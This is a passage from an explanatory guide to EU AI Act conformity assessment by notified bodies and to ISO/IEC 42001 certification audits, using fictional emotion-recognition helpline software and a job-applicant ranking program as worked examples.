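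The fourth choice is the threshold. Under Article 9, the company must set its metrics and thresholds before it tests the system, and they must suit the intended purpose. The assessor can check the date on which the company set a minimum recall of 55%, but will find it harder to judge whether 55% is high enough. A missed alert on the bank's helpline does little harm, since the customer stays with the first agent. If the bank instead ended calls with customers whom the software labelled as angry, a false alert would be much more serious.

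A standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to select, measure and document metrics and to leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities. They also point out that outsiders have less access and fewer resources, which makes these choices harder for them to assess. Two competent notified bodies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software without either breaking the rules. An assessor can more confidently require the company to state and justify its choices and not to change the threshold after seeing the results.

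### Access to data, further tests and the model

Under Annex VII, the notified body gets documents and, where relevant, full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. Developers use validation data to adjust a system and test data to check the finished version. The company may provide this access remotely, with security safeguards. Because the data include recordings of real customers, the assessor might listen to a sample on the company's own servers instead of taking copies.

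To test for bias by comparing error rates, the company may need to know callers' ethnic origin or disabilities. The new Article 4a allows a provider to use such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as long as no other party gains access to them. But Annex VII grants the notified body full access to the test data. Neither provision refers to the other, so it is unclear whether the assessor may see the sensitive data or has to rely on the company's results.

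If doubts remain, the notified body can require further evidence or tests. For example, it might ask the company to run the software on 500 new calls from customers over 70. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". The Act doesn't define when a company's tests are unsatisfactory, so a cautious notified body could run its own tests every time, while another might almost never do so.

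Access to the model itself is a last resort. The notified body can demand the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, only if all of these conditions are met:

- It needs the access to assess whether the system complies.
- It has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and they were insufficient.
- It makes a request with reasons.
- The access respects EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

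Suppose the helpline software raises many false alerts on calls from old mobile phones, and tests do not reveal why. The assessor might then ask to examine the model. The company could argue that another round of tests would be enough, and the Act does not define which means are "reasonable". In practice, the notified body has leverage because it can refuse the certificate if the company has not shown that its software complies.

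Access may also be less useful than expected. According to Verma and colleagues, the most complex models are the hardest to explain, and the Act provides no specific rules or techniques for explaining them in an audit. The company may also have built its product on another firm's speech model and not have the parameters. Annex IV requires the company to describe such components, but it would need a contract with the supplier that lets an assessor examine them.

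### The decision and when a refusal requires retraining

If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. The provider can appeal, since the Act requires an appeal procedure for notified bodies' decisions.

A refusal requires retraining only when the system fails the requirement on its training data. Suppose the helpline company trained its software almost entirely on speakers under 50. The notified body must explain what is wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the software before applying for a new assessment. It would not be enough to give the bank new instructions that warn of errors with older customers.

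Other failures can take less work to correct. If the logs omit important events, the company can change the logging and reapply with the same model. If the training data were sound but the test data included too few older customers, the company needs a better test. The new test may still show that the software needs retraining, but the rule in Annex VII does not require retraining in this case.

The rules on retraining, access, further tests, surveillance and changes to the quality management system also apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Changes to the AI system itself go through the procedures in product law, because the Annex VII rule on approving them does not apply to these products.

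### Surveillance after approval

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its quality management system. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and it must share all necessary information. The auditors give the company a report after each audit.

At the helpline company, the auditors might compare the monitoring plan with what staff did. The plan could call for a monthly review of 200 alerts, and the records might show that the reviews stopped in March. The auditors can also retest the certified software, but they do not have to. Annex VII does not set the interval between audits or require unannounced visits, so surveillance could involve one day a year reading files or regular new tests. If the notified body finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it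 must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

### Approval of changes

The company must tell the notified body about any intended change to its quality management system or to the list of AI systems it covers. The notified body then decides whether the modified quality management system still satisfies Article 17 or needs a reassessment.

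The provider must report every change to the software that could affect its compliance or intended purpose to the notified body that issued the certificate. The notified body decides whether it can approve the change with a supplement to the certificate or whether the software needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

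| Change to the helpline software | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A faster way to export monthly statistics | No approval needed, as compliance is not affected |
| Monthly retraining within limits set out in the technical documentation | Already covered by the first assessment |
| Correction of a fault that affected quiet speakers | Review by the notified body, probably followed by a supplement |
| Replacement of the speech model with one of a different type | Probably a new assessment |
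| Use of the software to judge whether loan applicants are lying | New assessment, because the purpose is different |

The exemption for planned changes is especially useful for systems that continue to learn after sale. To use it, the company must describe the changes in detail in its technical documentation and explain how the software will remain compliant. An assessor would learn very little from "We will retrain the model regularly." In a stronger plan, the company would name the source of the new calls and commit to testing the model after each round of retraining and restoring the old version if recall fell below 60% overall or 55% in any age group. The Act does not specify how precise a plan must be, so a notified body that accepts vague plans gives up much of its control over later versions.

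The customer can also trigger a new assessment. If the bank makes a substantial modification, for instance by retraining the software on its own calls in a way the company did not plan, Article 25 treats the bank as the new provider. The bank must then arrange an assessment, and the company must generally supply the documentation and technical access needed for it.

### When a changed system becomes a different one

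The definition of substantial modification is easy to apply when a system is given a new purpose but much harder to apply to a series of small updates. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease outbreak brings in more older patients than the developers expected. The provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and introduces a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes during this time. Accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists the program is still the certified one, but many of the doctors believe it is a different program and want a full reassessment.

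Under the Act, the answer depends on whether the provider planned these changes and whether they affected compliance. Compliance may have been affected even if accuracy stayed stable, because the explanations or the human oversight may have got worse. In Ferrario's example, the explanations were no longer useful to doctors talking to patients' families. The Act's preamble says a system should count as new when a change "may" affect compliance, but the definition requires that compliance "is affected". A provider that follows the definition could wait for evidence of a problem, whereas following the preamble would mean going back to the assessor sooner.

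Ferrario proposes a stricter test, adapted from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same if three things stay constant: its function, the commitments that make it trustworthy in its setting, and how fully it meets them. The commitments might include accuracy, fairness and explainability. By this test, the hospital's program has become a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes and the measure of trustworthiness allows for them.

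This would make an assessor's reasoning easier to check, because the provider would have to write down its commitments and measure them over time. But someone still has to choose the commitments and decide how to combine them into one level, which involves the same value judgements as choosing accuracy metrics. Read literally, the test would also classify an improved system as a new one. The test is therefore more useful as a list of questions for the assessor than as a rule for when to repeat an assessment.

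Ferrario also finds that the AI Act has no test for whether two Annex III systems are equivalent. In his example, an authority buys face recognition for two airports from one vendor. Both versions use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and more expensive, and the vendor and the authority disagree about whether they are different systems. Medical device law does have a concept of equivalence, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from a sufficiently similar device.

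If the helpline company adapted its software for a second customer, such as an airline, with a different alert level and another language, it would have to ask whether the bank's certificate covers that version. The technical documentation must identify the version, but the Act does not define how much two versions may differ and still count as one system. The notified body has to set that limit when it describes what it has certified.

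### Can product-safety methods assess fundamental rights?

The Act uses one procedure to protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Critics doubt that methods developed for lifts and machines can do this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that leaving the details to technical standards has worked in many traditional sectors, but consider this approach harder to apply to AI, because performance is statistical and the acceptable level depends on values and context. European standards bodies usually avoid such judgments, so the provider and the notified body it has hired may decide what level is acceptable.

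The Act's concept of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, adds to the difficulty. The provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For a lift, engineers can estimate how often a cable will fail and how many people would be injured. It is less clear how to rate the harm to a customer whose bank monitors her mood without her knowledge, or whether better service for other customers can make up for it. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The assessor can ask the company to make its software more accurate, but has little basis for objecting to a bank analysing its customers' feelings at all.

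The case for the Act's approach is that many violations of rights leave measurable traces. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica that found racial bias in COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict reoffending. An assessor can look for similar patterns in the helpline software before the bank uses it, whereas a court usually gets involved only after someone has been harmed and complained. Verma and colleagues regard the current problems of AI audits as solvable, and call for clearer guidelines, internationally harmonised rules and methods that examine the social setting as well as the technology.

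Measurement helps, but software can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose the software finds 60% of angry customers and wrongly flags 4% of calm ones in each of two groups of 1,000 callers. The first group has 100 angry customers and the second has 50. In the first group, 36 of 96 alerts are wrong (38%), and in the second, 38 of 68 (56%). The error rates are the same for both groups, but an alert about someone in the second group is more likely to be false. An assessor can establish both facts, but testing cannot determine which kind of equality the law requires.

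The AI Act also gives the Commission and other public bodies a role in protecting fundamental rights. If harmonised standards do not address these rights adequately, the Commission can, under certain conditions, write common specifications itself. Under Article 77, as amended, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that received complaints about the helpline could therefore request the company's error rates by group and reach its own conclusion, even if a notified body had already approved the software.

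## Who may act as a notified body

To become a notified body, an organisation needs a designation from the EU member state where it is established, under the procedure in Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in those products without this designation.

A fictional laboratory has tested speech recognition for ten years and wants to assess the helpline software. It has never been a notified body, so it has to go through the whole procedure.

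### From application to notification

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority. Article 28 allows the state to leave the assessment and monitoring of applicants to its national accreditation body. The authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and officials who assessed an applicant may not decide on its application.

The laboratory's application describes the assessments it wants to carry out, the procedure (here Annex VII) and the types of AI system. Under Article 29, the laboratory must include an accreditation certificate if it has one. If not, it must supply all the documents the authority needs to check and monitor the laboratory's compliance with Article 31, which sets the requirements for notified bodies.

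Accreditation is therefore optional, but it shortens the period for objections. Once satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which under Article 30 have two weeks to object to an accredited applicant and two months to object to one without accreditation. In the second case, the authority must also send them evidence of the applicant's competence and explain how it will monitor the body. The laboratory can start work if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the laboratory, then decides whether the designation is justified. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's assessment, which will probably take much longer than two months.

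The Commission gives each notified body an identification number and publishes a list of the bodies and the activities each may perform. According to Article 35, a body has only one number, even if it works under several EU laws. The number beside a CE mark therefore doesn't show whether the body may assess AI, and a buyer has to check the list to find out.

Notified bodies must be established under the law of a member state. Article 39 makes an exception for bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU, if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

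Member states can give the new task to existing authorities. According to *Notification*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the German authorities that already designate assessors for medical devices, radio equipment and other products will also designate assessors for the AI in those products, unless the government or parliament decides otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for radio equipment. Emotion recognition by voice belongs to none of these product sectors, so the arrangement does not determine which German authority would deal with the laboratory.

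### Monitoring and loss of designation

A notified body must update its documents whenever something relevant changes, such as when its only specialist in speech data leaves. To assess another type of AI system, it must apply again for the wider scope.

If the notifying authority finds that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Under Article 36, the notified body has ten days to tell its clients. The authority secures the files, works out which certificates are affected, and reports to the Commission and the other member states within three months. It also orders the notified body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

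The helpline software may be sound even if its assessor was unfit. Article 36(9) therefore keeps properly issued certificates valid for nine months after the assessor's designation is withdrawn, on two conditions. The authority in the provider's country must confirm that the software poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also take immediate responsibility for the software in writing and complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The second condition can be met only if another body has the right designation. If the laboratory were the only one in the EU that could assess emotion recognition by voice, the helpline company would lose its certificate through no fault of its own.

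A notified body can also decide to stop doing conformity assessments, but Article 36(3) requires at least a year's notice if the move is planned, so that clients have time to find another assessor.

A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, so a lenient national authority could put people across the EU at risk. The Commission can therefore investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt and ask the member state to correct the problem. If the state does not act, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation under Article 37.

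### Independence and the ban on consultancy

Article 31 requires the laboratory to be independent of the helpline company, of any other operator with an economic interest in the software, and of the company's competitors. A competitor would have a reason to delay the certificate, and the assessment would give it access to the company's trade secrets.

A notified body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is. Read literally, this rule covers all high-risk AI systems, not only the ones they assess, so it would stop a notified body from selling its own emotion recognition software even to customers who never need its certificate. The body may still use an assessed AI system that it needs for its own operations.

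Article 31 bars notified bodies from doing anything that could compromise their judgement or integrity, particularly consultancy. An assessor who had designed a company's bias tests would have to judge their own work. The Act doesn't define consultancy, so it is unclear whether some services are barred.

| Service for the helpline company | May the laboratory provide it? |
|---|---|
| Explaining which documents Annex VII requires | Yes |
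| Stating in a refusal that the training data include too few older customers | Yes, since it must give detailed reasons |
| Drawing up a plan for collecting calls from older customers | No |
| Writing the risk management procedure or the technical documentation | No |
| Carrying out a trial assessment before the application | Doubtful, especially if it suggests solutions as well as listing gaps |
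| Teaching a public course on the AI Act | Probably, if it gives no advice on the company's own system |

The ban burdens small providers. The assessor can tell a twelve-person company what is wrong with its software, but the company has to work out the solution itself or pay somebody else for advice.

The specific ban covers the notified body, its top management and the staff who carry out assessments, but not other companies under the same owner, so an inspection group could own both a notified body and a consulting firm. However, Article 31 requires procedures that protect impartiality throughout the notified body's organisation, so the authority would have reason to ask whether the two firms share managers or sales targets. The article does not stop the client from paying its assessor, which is a separate source of pressure.

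### Expertise, subcontractors and confidentiality

A notified body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. To assess the helpline software, the laboratory would need people who understand speech models and can judge how the company labelled its recordings. It would also need someone who understands discrimination and privacy, which its engineers may not have learned about in ten years of measuring speech recognition errors.

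Article 31 doesn't specify degrees, years of experience or a minimum number of staff, so two authorities could judge the same team differently. In November 2025 the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on assessors' competences and the designation procedure. These would be most useful if they described what an assessor of each type of system must be able to do, such as find errors in a set of test results.

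The laboratory can subcontract some of the work, such as testing the software on regional accents. Article 33 sets these conditions:

- The helpline company must agree.
- The subcontractor must meet the requirements of Article 31 as well.
- The laboratory must inform the notifying authority and remain fully responsible for the work.
- It must keep its records on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontract ends.

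A notified body cannot subcontract all of its expertise, because Article 31 requires it to have enough knowledge in-house to evaluate the work of outside parties. Someone on its staff must be able to notice, for instance, that a subcontractor's accent test used only actors.

Staff and subcontractors must keep what they learn confidential, except where the law requires disclosure. They cannot invoke professional secrecy against the notifying authority, which needs to see how the laboratory reached its decisions. The laboratory also needs suitable cybersecurity, since it may hold customers' recordings and, in rare cases, the model itself.

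A notified body must have "appropriate" liability insurance unless the member state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum sum, but a laboratory that assesses software for diagnosing cancer would presumably need more cover than one that assesses software for a helpline.

### Why accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065

If the laboratory seeks accreditation, the accreditation body has to choose a standard to judge it against, because the AI Act does not name one. In its *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project Report* (2026), European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, selects one preferred standard for each assessment procedure in EU product law. According to the report, if each country made its own choice, accreditations might not be comparable, and assessors in some countries would face higher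 costs than their competitors elsewhere.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the preferred standard for Annex VII. The annex requires a review of the technical documentation as well as an audit of the quality management system, and European Accreditation regards that review as product certification. Each of the two main alternatives covers only part of this work.

| Standard | Written for | Suitability for Annex VII |
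|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, services and processes | Covers the review of the software and its documentation, and draws on other standards for tests, inspections and audits |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Covers the audit of the company, but does not establish that the auditor can assess software |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Covers the examination of a product, but not the audit of a quality management system |

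ISO/IEC 17065 can cover all of this because it refers to the other standards. A certifier that runs its own tests must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, and one that carries out its own inspections must meet those of ISO/IEC 17020. However, European Accreditation notes that national accreditation bodies still need to agree on which clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system audits, apply when a product certifier also audits a quality system. Until they do, two accredited certifiers could have to meet different requirements for the quality system half of Annex VII.

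Some accreditation bodies preferred ISO/IEC 17020 to ISO/IEC 17065 for type examination (Module B). The project team replied that this module includes a design review, which goes beyond inspection. Others objected that ISO/IEC 17065 does not mention professional judgement, which an assessor often needs. The team answered that the standard's general competence requirements include it. This reply is fairly weak for AI, where much depends on judging what level of accuracy is appropriate.

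When an assessment relies on full quality assurance (Module H), as it can for some radio equipment, the preferred standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the auditor must also have specific product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider this combination adequate for examining both the company and its AI system. Their conclusion depends on what accreditation bodies count as product knowledge, because an auditor can know radio equipment well without being able to evaluate a machine learning model inside it.

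European Accreditation says the preferred standards have been mandatory since April 2023, and that accreditation bodies may deviate from them only if the notifying authorities have published a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the standards are not legally binding. The two statements are compatible because European Accreditation can bind its members but cannot change the law.

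ISO/IEC 17065 also has a legal effect, because under Article 32 of the AI Act a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy Article 31, as far as those standards cover its requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of any product, so an accreditation certificate based on it is weak evidence that the applicant knows about AI, unless the accreditation body has also tested that knowledge.

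### The codes in Annex XIV

An expert in medical images may know little about speech. The European Union's 2026 amendment therefore added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Applicants must use the codes in their applications, and authorities use them when they notify the Commission. There are three groups:

- **Product codes (AIP).** Eleven codes correspond to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. AIP 0102 stands for toys, for example, and AIP 0111 for medical devices. The numbering starts at 0102 because machinery, formerly first on the list, has moved to Section B.
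- **Biometric codes (AIB).** AIB 0201 covers identifying people at a distance, AIB 0202 sorting them into categories by biometric data, and AIB 0203 recognising emotions.
- **Technology codes (AIH).** Eight codes describe the kind of AI. They can apply to products and biometric systems alike.

The laboratory needs AIB 0203 because the helpline software recognises emotions. The technology codes it needs depend on how the software works. The basic version is a machine learning system trained on recordings, so the laboratory would also apply for AIH 0202.

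| Technology code | What it covers | When the helpline software would require it |
|---|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation | If it used fixed rules about pitch and volume |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data | If it also used the customer's account history |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | For the basic version |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text | If it also analysed a transcript of the call |
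| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video | If the bank introduced video calls |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment | Possibly, if it kept learning from agents' reactions |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models | If the company built it on a general-purpose speech model |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI | If it acted on its own, for instance by deciding to offer an angry customer a refund |

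The codes for ordinary machine learning distinguish between audio, text and images, but the code for generative AI, AIH 0301, does not. A body that has worked only with text chatbots could therefore apply for it. When examining the applicant's staff, the authority would have to find out that they know nothing about speech.

It is also unclear how to classify AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. AIH 0401 mentions agentic AI but is meant for technologies that no other code covers, and an agent built on a large language model also fits AIH 0301, so a cautious applicant would ask for both codes.

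Annex XIV also has no rule on how a body may combine its codes. Suppose the laboratory gained AIH 0204 for its work on face recognition, and AIH 0202 and AIB 0203 for the helpline software. It is unclear from the list whether the laboratory could then assess software that recognises emotions from faces, which it has never done. The Commission can add, remove or move codes without a new law if technology or scientific knowledge changes.

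### One application for two laws

The 2026 amendment introduced a single application and a unified assessment for bodies that want a designation under both the AI Act and a product law. This is meant to avoid repeating checks. For example, a body that assesses medical devices has already shown an authority that it is independent and insured. Bodies already designated under the product law can use the same procedure. They apply to the authority responsible for that law, unless the member state has chosen a different authority for the AI Act.

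The single procedure is available only if the product law itself provides for one. The amendment's preamble mentions the two medical device regulations as examples of the laws concerned. In other sectors, a body may still have to apply separately, but it can reuse its existing documents and certificates to speed up the process.

A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. The designation then covers all the Section A laws under which the body is already designated. This saves work, but a body that is expert in AI for medical images may know much less about AI in lifts. The technology codes should help the authority spot such gaps. The single application does not benefit the laboratory, because no product law covers the helpline software.

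### The transitional rule

The amended Article 43(3) lets bodies notified under a Section A product law assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. They may do so if an authority has already checked four parts of Article 31 as part of the existing notification: independence, the ban on involvement and consultancy, professional integrity and competence, and sufficient staff with knowledge of AI. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

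The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the temporary right. The preamble says the right should last 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028 even for a body still waiting for a decision. In that case, the rule would only help manufacturers who want an assessment well before the duties for their products start in August 2028, and a slow authority could leave a body unable to carry out assessments when demand is highest. However, a body that applied on time could argue from the article's wording that it may continue.

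The argument for the rule is that it helps avoid a shortage of assessors. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that full designation under the AI Act could take too long to supply enough of them. It also feared that some countries would be late in passing the necessary laws and setting up authorities. A shortage could disrupt the market for medical software and keep new devices from patients. Team-NB wanted to add the AI requirements to the existing codes for medical software, which it called a fast and easy route that would not weaken scrutiny of the bodies. The amendment partly met this request. Team-NB's members can use their existing notification for a time, but they still have to apply under the AI Act.

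The case against is that experience with a product does not guarantee competence in AI. Team-NB says its members have assessed AI in medical devices for years, and it expects the main difficulties to be administrative and legal. But it represents the bodies that would benefit, and its paper includes no test results or staff numbers to support the claim. It also acknowledges that the AI Act adds substantial requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights, and calls for more guidance on them. Assessors would need secure access to manufacturers' data and good independent data sets for their own tests. Faster designation would not solve these problems, which are partly technical.

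The argument for the rule is strongest for medical software, because assessors in that field already examine programs and their clinical performance. It is much weaker for lift inspection, where a body may have spent decades checking brakes and cables. The condition on AI staff should exclude such a body if its authority never assessed its AI expertise. But Article 43(3) relies on the earlier assessment as evidence and does not require a new decision before the body starts work. An authority that accepts a general check of technical competence could therefore let bodies with little knowledge of AI issue certificates until it examines their applications.

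## ISO/IEC 42001 certification: what is audited and by whom

To certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, auditors check whether its AI management system meets the standard and whether staff follow the system. They read policies and records and interview people, but they don't have to test the AI systems. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two.

Two other standards contain the rules for auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, information security or AI. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces most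 clauses of both.

A fictional firm with 200 staff sells payroll software and one AI product, a program that ranks job applicants. Customers keep asking how the firm controls the AI, so it applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its work on the ranking program.

### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a firm that already follows one of those can extend its existing procedures. The table shows the main requirements.

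| Subject | What the organisation must do | What the hiring firm might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers | A statement that it covers the development, sale and support of the ranking program |
| Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A decision that the head of product can stop a release |
| Risk assessment | Identify and rate AI risks, then choose measures against them | A list of risks, such as ranking qualified older applicants too low |
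| AI impact assessment | Assess possible consequences for individuals, groups and society | A study of what happens to applicants whom the program ranks last |
| Objectives | Set objectives for AI and plan how to reach them | A target of answering every applicant's complaint within ten days |
| Internal audit and review | Check the management system at planned intervals and report to top management | An annual internal audit and minutes of the management meeting that discussed it |
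| Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A record of why a release went out untested, and what changed afterwards |

The impact assessment is the part that differs most from older management standards. A wrongly rejected applicant costs the firm nothing and will probably never complain, so an ordinary business risk assessment could miss the harm. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to consider the consequences for such people and to use the results in its risk assessment.

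The standard does not set a maximum error rate or prescribe a measure of fairness. The firm decides which risks are acceptable, and the auditors check whether it applied its own criteria consistently.

### The Annex A controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risks, under nine headings: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define quality requirements for its data. Another requires it to document how it will verify and validate an AI system and which criteria it will use.

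The firm first chooses controls to address the risks it has assessed, then checks them against Annex A for omissions. It can add its own controls and leave out Annex A controls it doesn't need. It lists the controls in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding them.

Suppose the firm excludes the controls on using AI systems because it develops the program but does not use it. The auditors would probably ask whether the firm's personnel department uses the program to rank applicants. If it does, the firm is also a user, and the reason for the exclusion no longer holds.

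The firm proposes the scope, but the certification body has to check it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the firm couldn't leave out the team that labels its training data. The firm must also address services it shares or buys, such as the cloud servers the program runs on. It can leave its payroll software out of the scope. If the firm later launched a program that scores video interviews, the certificate would not cover it until the certification body had reviewed an extension.

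### How many days the audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules for audit time. According to NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, which also certifies companies, the calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. The certification body then adjusts the result by percentages for factors such as a regulated sector, complex AI systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

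*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, an article by the US certification body Sensiba, gives the starting figures and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006. Only people who work on AI count, and part-time staff and contractors count by the hours they spend on it. If the hiring firm has 24 people working full-time on the program, eight employees who spend half their time on it and four half-time contractors, its AI headcount is 30.

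| Role of the organisation | Auditor days for 26–45 people |
|---|---|
| AI user | 6 |
| AI developer or provider | 6 |
| AI producer | 8.5 |
| Several roles | 11.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the full life cycle, from design to deployment. The hiring firm fits this description, so the calculation starts at 8.5 auditor days, or a little over four days for two auditors. If its personnel department also used the program, the calculation would start at 11.5 days. Adding 20% for a sensitive use would raise 8.5 days to 10.2.

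Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. In Sensiba's figures, a producer with ten AI staff needs five days, and one with 175 needs 13. The starting figure doesn't depend on the number of AI systems, so a team of ten starts with five days whether it maintains one model or twenty. Any extra time for the additional models has to come from the adjustment for complexity.

The time also has to cover writing the report and discussions within the audit team. Whether technical experts' hours count is less clear. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes them from the audit's duration, but the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 relate to the activities of auditors and any technical experts on site. If experts' hours count, two days' work by a machine learning specialist would leave the auditors 6.5 of the 8.5 days.

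### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors check whether the firm is ready for the main audit. They read its AI policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability and other required documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* reports that this typically takes one or two days.

At the hiring firm, the auditors might find that the impact assessment covers recruiters but not applicants, or that nobody has done an internal audit. They would record these as areas of concern, which could become formal findings in stage 2 if the firm didn't correct them. The certification body has to allow time for the corrections, and it can postpone or cancel stage 2.

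ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written report on stage 1. Before starting stage 2, the certification body must review the report and confirm that the stage 2 team has the right skills. For instance, if stage 1 reveals that the program relies on a large language model, the team may need somebody who understands such models.

The certification body must also ask before the audit whether the firm will withhold any confidential information. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot take place until they agree on access. An ISO auditor therefore has to negotiate, unlike a notified body, which has a legal right to see test data when its task requires it.

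### Stage 2: interviews, records and sampling

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the firm follows its own policies and whether the management system works. They interview staff, watch them at work and examine records. They might ask a developer to explain how the team tested the last release, then compare the answer with the written procedure and the signed test report.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to gather evidence by "appropriate sampling" but does not specify how many records to check. The table shows a plausible sample for the hiring firm.

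| Available evidence from the past year | Sample | What the auditors look for |
|---|---|---|
| 14 releases of the ranking program | 3 | Test results, approval by the right person, and a decision consistent with the firm's criteria |
| 22 additions to the training data | 4 | Records of where the data came from and of the quality checks |
| 60 complaints from applicants | 8 | An investigation, a reply and, where necessary, a change to the program |
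| 30 full-time equivalents of AI work | Interviews with 9 people | Whether they know their responsibilities and how to report a problem |
| 5 suppliers | 2 | Contracts that state who is responsible for what |

A sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose the firm skipped the tests for two of its 14 releases. If the auditors picked three releases at random, they would have a 60% chance of missing both. They could improve their odds by asking which releases were urgent and examining those. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they must tell the client that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain, and the audit report must include a disclaimer saying so.

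Auditors can do some of the work remotely, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to analyse the risks first and prohibits remote methods that would make the audit unacceptably less effective. If a software firm keeps all its records online, auditors may learn as much from a video call as from a visit, though it is harder to tell over video whether an employee is answering from memory or reading a prepared text.

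### Nonconformities and the decision

When the firm fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. They must name the requirement and describe the evidence. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One missing signature would normally be minor, but the lack of a working procedure for testing releases would be major. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

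The firm has to work out the cause of a nonconformity and propose a correction. The auditors may not suggest either, since they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. They can point out opportunities for improvement, but they may not recommend a specific solution or record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement.

The certification body must verify that the firm has corrected every major nonconformity before granting the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, it need only accept the firm's plan for a correction, so a firm can be certified while some known faults remain. If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

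The auditors recommend a certification decision, but someone who did not take part in the audit must make it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, this person can have fairly general knowledge if someone else with the necessary technical skills reviews the audit report. The firm can appeal a refusal, and the people handling the appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the decision.

### Surveillance and recertification

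The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in years when it recertifies the firm, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, so the hiring firm's would take about three days. The initial audit covers all the Annex A controls in scope, but a surveillance audit often covers only some of them.

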